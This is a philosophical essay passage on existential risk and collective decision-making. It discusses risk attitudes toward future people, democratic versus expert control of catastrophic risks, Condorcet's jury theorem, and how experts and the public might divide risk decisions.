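Their third objection is that a person who fears a miserable future should try to make the future less miserable. She could work against permanent dictatorship, war or factory farming. Suppose two projects reduce the chance of misery by the same amount, but one makes a good future more likely and the other makes extinction more likely. The first is better whatever her risk attitude. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire. Many people want children, so people are very unlikely to choose extinction voluntarily.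 The more realistic means, such as wars and engineered diseases, could easily leave survivors in a worse world.

This seems the most damaging of the three objections, because it holds even if Pettigrew is right about everything else. It shows only that trying to end humanity is probably a poor way to prevent misery, not that a cautious person should want humanity to survive. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge this, and leave open whether an earlier extinction would be better than a later one if those were the only options.

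### Respecting the attitudes of people who may never exist

Mogensen asks what respect for other people's risk attitudes would require when a decision affects a group. One method, which Pettigrew uses, is to add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply a shared risk attitude to the totals. Another is to use each person's own risk attitude to work out how good the gamble is for them, and then add up the results.

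The two methods can disagree even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. In an example from Mogensen's earlier version, two people can each have a welfare of 5, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both square their probabilities. The coin toss is certain to produce a total of 11 instead of 10, so Pettigrew's method recommends it. But the toss is worth only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each person, so the method would impose a gamble that both reject.

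Pettigrew replies that a decision-maker has to justify her choice of risk attitude, not the decision itself, to the people affected. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, and the two people seem unlikely to be satisfied with it. If the aim is to respect their attitudes, the second method seems right.

The second method fails when a decision affects who will exist. To work out how good a gamble is for someone, we need to know her welfare in every possible outcome, and she has no level of welfare in an outcome where she never exists. Some philosophers would count her welfare there as zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who doesn't exist could have any level of welfare, even zero.

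He also considers grouping the outcomes that contain the same people, working out how good each group of outcomes is for those people, and then applying the risk attitude again to the results. In his example, this method gives one gamble a value of 6.67. He then changes a single outcome by adding a person whose life is worth living, and leaves everyone else as they were. The value drops to 4.56 because the extra person's existence changes which outcomes the method groups together.

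Mogensen says he knows of no rule that respects everyone's risk attitude when the population is fixed and still gives acceptable results when the population varies, but he hasn't proved that none could exist. Until someone finds one, neither Buchak nor Pettigrew can justify extreme caution about the distant future by appealing to respect for future people's risk attitudes.

People who are already alive don't raise this difficulty. All 8.3 billion of them exist in every outcome of a decision made today, including outcomes in which they die early, so each can judge the gamble by her own attitude to risk. Maria and Ines can each say how much risk they would accept, though nobody can say how much their great-grandchildren would accept.

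## Equal votes or expert judgement

Even if everyone alive can say how much risk they would accept, their answers may not deserve equal weight. Someone who has studied nuclear strategy for thirty years presumably knows things that most voters don't. Some philosophers also doubt that one person, one vote is a good way to make decisions that humanity has to get right the first time.

### A small field with unusual values

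The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp defend equal voice in *Democratising Risk*. They criticise the small academic field that studies existential risk. They argue that its most influential work relies on the beliefs that we should maximise total well-being in the universe, that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. Under the field's original definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe.

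Few people seem to hold all three beliefs, though the evidence is thin. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, and maximising total well-being is only one of those theories. Of the 760 members of a transhumanist association who answered a 2007 survey, 90 per cent were men. Neither survey covered the general public. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view can be true, but they object to a small group, with funding from billionaires and growing influence on governments, choosing risks for everyone else.

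One of their examples is Bostrom's suggestion that the world might need constant surveillance if a new technology let almost anyone destroy civilisation. Everybody might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which would also be very useful to a dictator. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than anything else could reasonably accept the tags, while someone who cares more about liberty could consider them a disaster.

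Cremer and Kemp follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining democracy as rule by many people who think in different ways and have equal power over decisions. These people decide through both discussion and a way of combining their preferences, such as a majority vote. On this definition, a procedure can be more or less democratic. Cremer and Kemp suggest surveys, assemblies in which people from around the world discuss the futures they want, and a research field with more varied members. Proposals for reducing existential risk would go through assemblies and then need the approval of a wider group of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risk.

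They also expect democracies to avoid the worst decisions. Democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and ordinary citizens would almost never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a splendid future. This argument is convincing if the voters might be among the billion, but voters may protect people in other countries or centuries less reliably.

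### Can an unrepresentative minority be right?

Critics replied online that majorities have often been badly wrong. A few hundred years ago, most people had views about women and other races that now seem abhorrent, and most people today accept extreme suffering among farm animals. The critics asked whether, if we should distrust a view because few people hold it, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have given up campaigning for reform.

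Minorities can still argue for their views when everyone has an equal voice. Mill proposed votes for women in the British Parliament in 1867 and lost. He was free to go on arguing, but he couldn't impose the reform. British women waited another half-century for the vote, and a similar delay in preventing extinction could be fatal. But most people with unusual views don't turn out to be right, as Mill did, and a rule that let every confident minority act on its views would also let the mistaken ones act.

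The critics also worried that if the public had to approve all spending on existential risk, philanthropists might have to hand their funds to a government or a world assembly. A typical person worldwide might well spend less on engineered pandemics or AI safety than specialists do, and committees that need broad agreement tend to avoid long shots and neglected causes. This objection applies to majority control of every grant, which Cremer and Kemp don't propose. They want wider approval for policies, and don't suggest replacing researchers with citizens.

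They also limit their complaint to a subject that "fundamentally affects the whole of humanity". An animal charity with mistaken views may waste its donors' money, but a mistaken policy on existential risk could kill everyone. This is a good reason for public control over actions that endanger people or restrict their freedom, but a weaker one for public control over research. Funding a telescope to look for asteroids endangers nobody and hardly needs humanity's permission, whereas funding a laboratory to make a flu virus more contagious puts everyone at risk, even if the aim is to help doctors prepare for it.

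### Would people who cared about survival insist on democracy?

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, share this concern for survival but conclude that justice may not require democracy. They use a thought experiment by Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they can't favour themselves because they don't know their position in society or even their generation. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes equal votes and equal access to public office.

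According to Porter and Gibbons, people behind the veil would want earlier generations to have kept existential risk low, because their own lives might depend on it. They would also know that democracies tend to neglect the distant future, as Thompson argued, and that voters have little reason to study difficult subjects or give up comfortable mistakes, because a single vote hardly ever changes a result. Since nobody knows which political system keeps existential risk lowest, people behind the veil would have a reason not to require democracy. They could instead allow societies to experiment, for example by giving better-informed voters more power or by choosing legislators by lottery.

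Porter and Gibbons compare this to a man called Forrest who must bet on several horse races before he has time to inspect all the horses. One colt hobbles past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in even worse condition, but Forrest still has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

But some alternatives to democracy have already been tried, and Porter and Gibbons don't deny that today's democracies do better than today's dictatorships. They reply that this proves little about societies that protect individual freedom without giving everyone an equal vote, because hardly anyone has tried such a system. Many scholars also credit the peace and prosperity of democracies to their liberal institutions rather than their elections.

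Our ignorance about which system is safest applies just as much to rule by experts or by lottery, so it can't be a reason to prefer either. Porter and Gibbons argue only for permitting alternatives to democracy, and they accept that other considerations, such as the self-respect that equal citizenship gives people, might still justify requiring it. But permission to experiment is valuable only if people can learn from an experiment and end it when it fails.

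Finding out which system handles existential risk better would be difficult because, as Porter and Gibbons acknowledge, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to compare them. Researchers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how well informed and far-sighted a government's decisions were. Comparing countries wouldn't help much. If one country gives experts more votes, another keeps equal votes, and both still exist in 2100, their survival is weak evidence for either system, because a catastrophe caused by one would have killed the people of both.

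Ending a failed experiment could be harder still, since people who had lost their votes couldn't vote to get them back. Porter and Gibbons would keep Rawls's other protections, including liberty of conscience, and would allow unequal political power only if it benefited everyone, including those with less of it. But the people with less power would find it hard to enforce that condition. Porter and Gibbons also count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe, so an experiment that went badly enough could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

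Small, temporary experiments would avoid most of these dangers. A city could let a randomly chosen assembly run its flood defences for five years, after which the elected council would automatically take over again. Porter and Gibbons suspect that, of the reforms they consider, randomly selected legislatures would do most to counteract voters' ignorance, although they think bodies that screened out the least informed might do better. Cremer and Kemp, on the other side of the debate, also favour assemblies of ordinary citizens.

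### Guardians for nuclear weapons

Plato thought that philosophers should rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) calls rule by such an elite "guardianship" in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile. He considers nuclear weapons the best case for guardianship, because few subjects are as complicated and none could harm more people.

A true guardian would need technical knowledge, moral understanding and the will to pursue the public good. Dahl argues that nuclear experts have no special claim to moral understanding. A physicist can calculate how many people a warhead would kill, and a general can estimate how the enemy would respond. Neither skill equips them to judge whether it is right to threaten millions of civilians to prevent a war, or when surrender would be better than fighting on.

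Dahl imagines a choice between two strategies. The first is more likely to prevent nuclear war, but if war came it would kill almost the whole population of the United States. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Suppose the chance of war is 10 per cent under the first strategy and 40 per cent under the second. Expected deaths are then about 10 per cent of the population under both. An expert could know all these numbers and still have no better idea than anyone else which strategy to choose.

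Experts can also be wrong about technical matters. When the United States decided to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, many critics, relying on common sense, warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. Dahl also reports that the US air defence command's warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply in 1982. These examples suggest that outsiders sometimes notice what specialists miss, though they don't show how often experts fail.

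Even so, a democracy can leave many decisions to experts. Dahl distinguishes delegating authority, which people can take back, from giving it up permanently. A parliament can let an independent central bank set interest rates because it can change the law if the bank does badly. People who hand power to guardians can recover it only by revolution.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko questions universal suffrage on the grounds that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That may well be true of the skills. But somebody has to identify the most capable people, and an elite that chooses its own members is likely to choose people who agree with it.

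One of Dahl's arguments for democracy doesn't work for existential risk. He says that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes, but no one would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone. His argument from caution is stronger. He thinks an imperfect democracy is a misfortune but an imperfect authoritarian government is an abomination, so people who want to avoid the worst outcome should choose democracy. But extinction would be worse than either, so the argument assumes that expert guardians wouldn't greatly reduce the chance of it.

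*Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* argues that only a world government can deal with global warming, and that there may be too little time to create a democratic one, so people should consider a despotic one as a last resort. Jonathan Sumption, a former UK Supreme Court judge, raised a difficulty in an interview with IAI, which is that someone has to decide which emergencies justify abandoning the usual procedures, and if people disagree about that, only force can settle it.

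There is also little reason to assume that emergency powers save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, since governments may use them when a response is already going badly. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a despot would handle a catastrophe better.

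### Can a thousand voters beat eleven experts?

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to trust majority votes on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a new virus can spread through the air. It assumes that voters answer independently and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these assumptions, a majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

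If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 63 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 about 84 per cent, and a majority of 1,001 over 99.9 per cent. On average, about 551 of the 1,001 voters answer correctly. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer do, but chance usually moves the number by only about 16.

The result depends heavily on voters' judgements being independent. Suppose all 1,001 voters rely on the same news report, which is accurate three-quarters of the time. Each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right when the report is accurate and a 40 per cent chance when it is misleading. Each is still right 55 per cent of the time overall, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. But the majority almost always sides with the report, so it is right only 75 per cent of the time, and polling all 8.3 billion people wouldn't improve that.

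| Group | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 11 independent experts, each right 70% of the time | 92% |
| 1,001 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | Over 99.9% |
| 1,001 voters who rely on the same report, each right 55% of the time | 75% |
| 1,001 independent voters, each right 45% of the time | Under 0.1% |

The last row worries Porter and Gibbons. They doubt that most voters are right more than half the time on many important political questions, and some evidence suggests that voters make systematic mistakes about economics. They add that the correct option is often not on the ballot. For questions about extinction, nobody can check which row is closest to the truth, because there are no past extinctions to compare people's answers with.

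The same problem affects the experts. Dahl cites a review of forecasting studies in many fields that found little practical benefit from expertise. Experts also share errors when they train in the same places and read the same papers. Cremer and Kemp point out that most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. If the eleven experts all relied on one faulty model, their 92 per cent would fall too.

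Cremer and Kemp also cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argue that a varied group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a more uniform group of individually better ones. Porter and Gibbons reply that this holds only if the varied group's members are competent enough. Both points support recruiting experts from more countries and disciplines, which would make their errors more independent without lowering the standard of knowledge.

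The jury theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. A large vote might show whether Maria or Tom is right about the danger, but not whether Maria or Ines is right about accepting it.

### Experts estimate the risk, the public sets the limit

A natural compromise is for independent experts to estimate the chance that a project would kill everyone, and for the public to decide how high a chance to accept. If a world assembly set the limit at 1 in 10,000 and the experts estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000, the project would stop. The public could set this limit without understanding the engineering or relying on experts to judge how much people value the future.

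Sumption defends a similar division in his IAI interview, though he gives the final decision to politicians. He thinks the British government was wrong to treat the Covid-19 pandemic as a purely scientific problem. Scientists could assess how a lockdown would affect the spread of the disease, but a lockdown would also affect schools, businesses and the rest of society, and he thinks only politicians can weigh all these effects.

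The division is hard to maintain because the acceptable level of risk depends on what people would get in return. Maria would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of extinction for the technology in the earlier vote, but presumably almost none for a slightly better phone. The public therefore can't set one limit for every project. It needs to know the likely benefits and the alternatives, and it will depend on experts for much of that information too.

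Experts must also decide what counts as an existential risk. Suppose two experts agree on everything that would happen under a permanent ban on advanced AI. One reports a high existential risk because she thinks humanity would lose most of its potential if technology stopped advancing. The other counts only extinction and reports a low risk. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Asking experts only about extinction would remove much of this problem, though Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective.

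Experts' estimates of the risk from a new technology may be very far apart, and someone has to choose how to combine them. As with the estimates of Maria, Tom and Ines, the average might stop a project that the median would allow. Choosing between them partly means deciding whether it is worse to take too high a risk or to give up a project that would have been safe. The public should choose the method as well as the limit, preferably before anyone sees the estimates, so that officials can't pick whichever method gives the answer they want.

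Values can influence the estimates themselves. Dahl observes that when almost nothing about a danger is certain, even experts rely mainly on impressions and intuitions, including moral ones. He quotes John Kemeny, who led the official inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny described distinguished scientists whose beliefs sometimes bordered on fanaticism, and who spoke with certainty about things they knew to be only slight possibilities. An AI researcher who owns shares in the company she is assessing has a financial reason to make the same kind of mistake.

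An expert's estimate is still better than a voter's guess, but for these reasons experts should publish their assumptions and disagreements, and nobody should assess a project they stand to profit from. The public, or officials it can vote out, should also be able to replace the experts. Under these conditions, the public would be delegating to experts in Dahl's sense, not making them guardians.

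Secrecy could still defeat a limit set by voters. Dahl wrote in 1953 that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Van Buuren argues in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that secrecy still cuts citizens off from nuclear decisions. If an AI company kept its most alarming test results secret, voters could set a strict limit and never learn that the company had exceeded it. Independent inspectors would need access to those results and the right to publish what they found.
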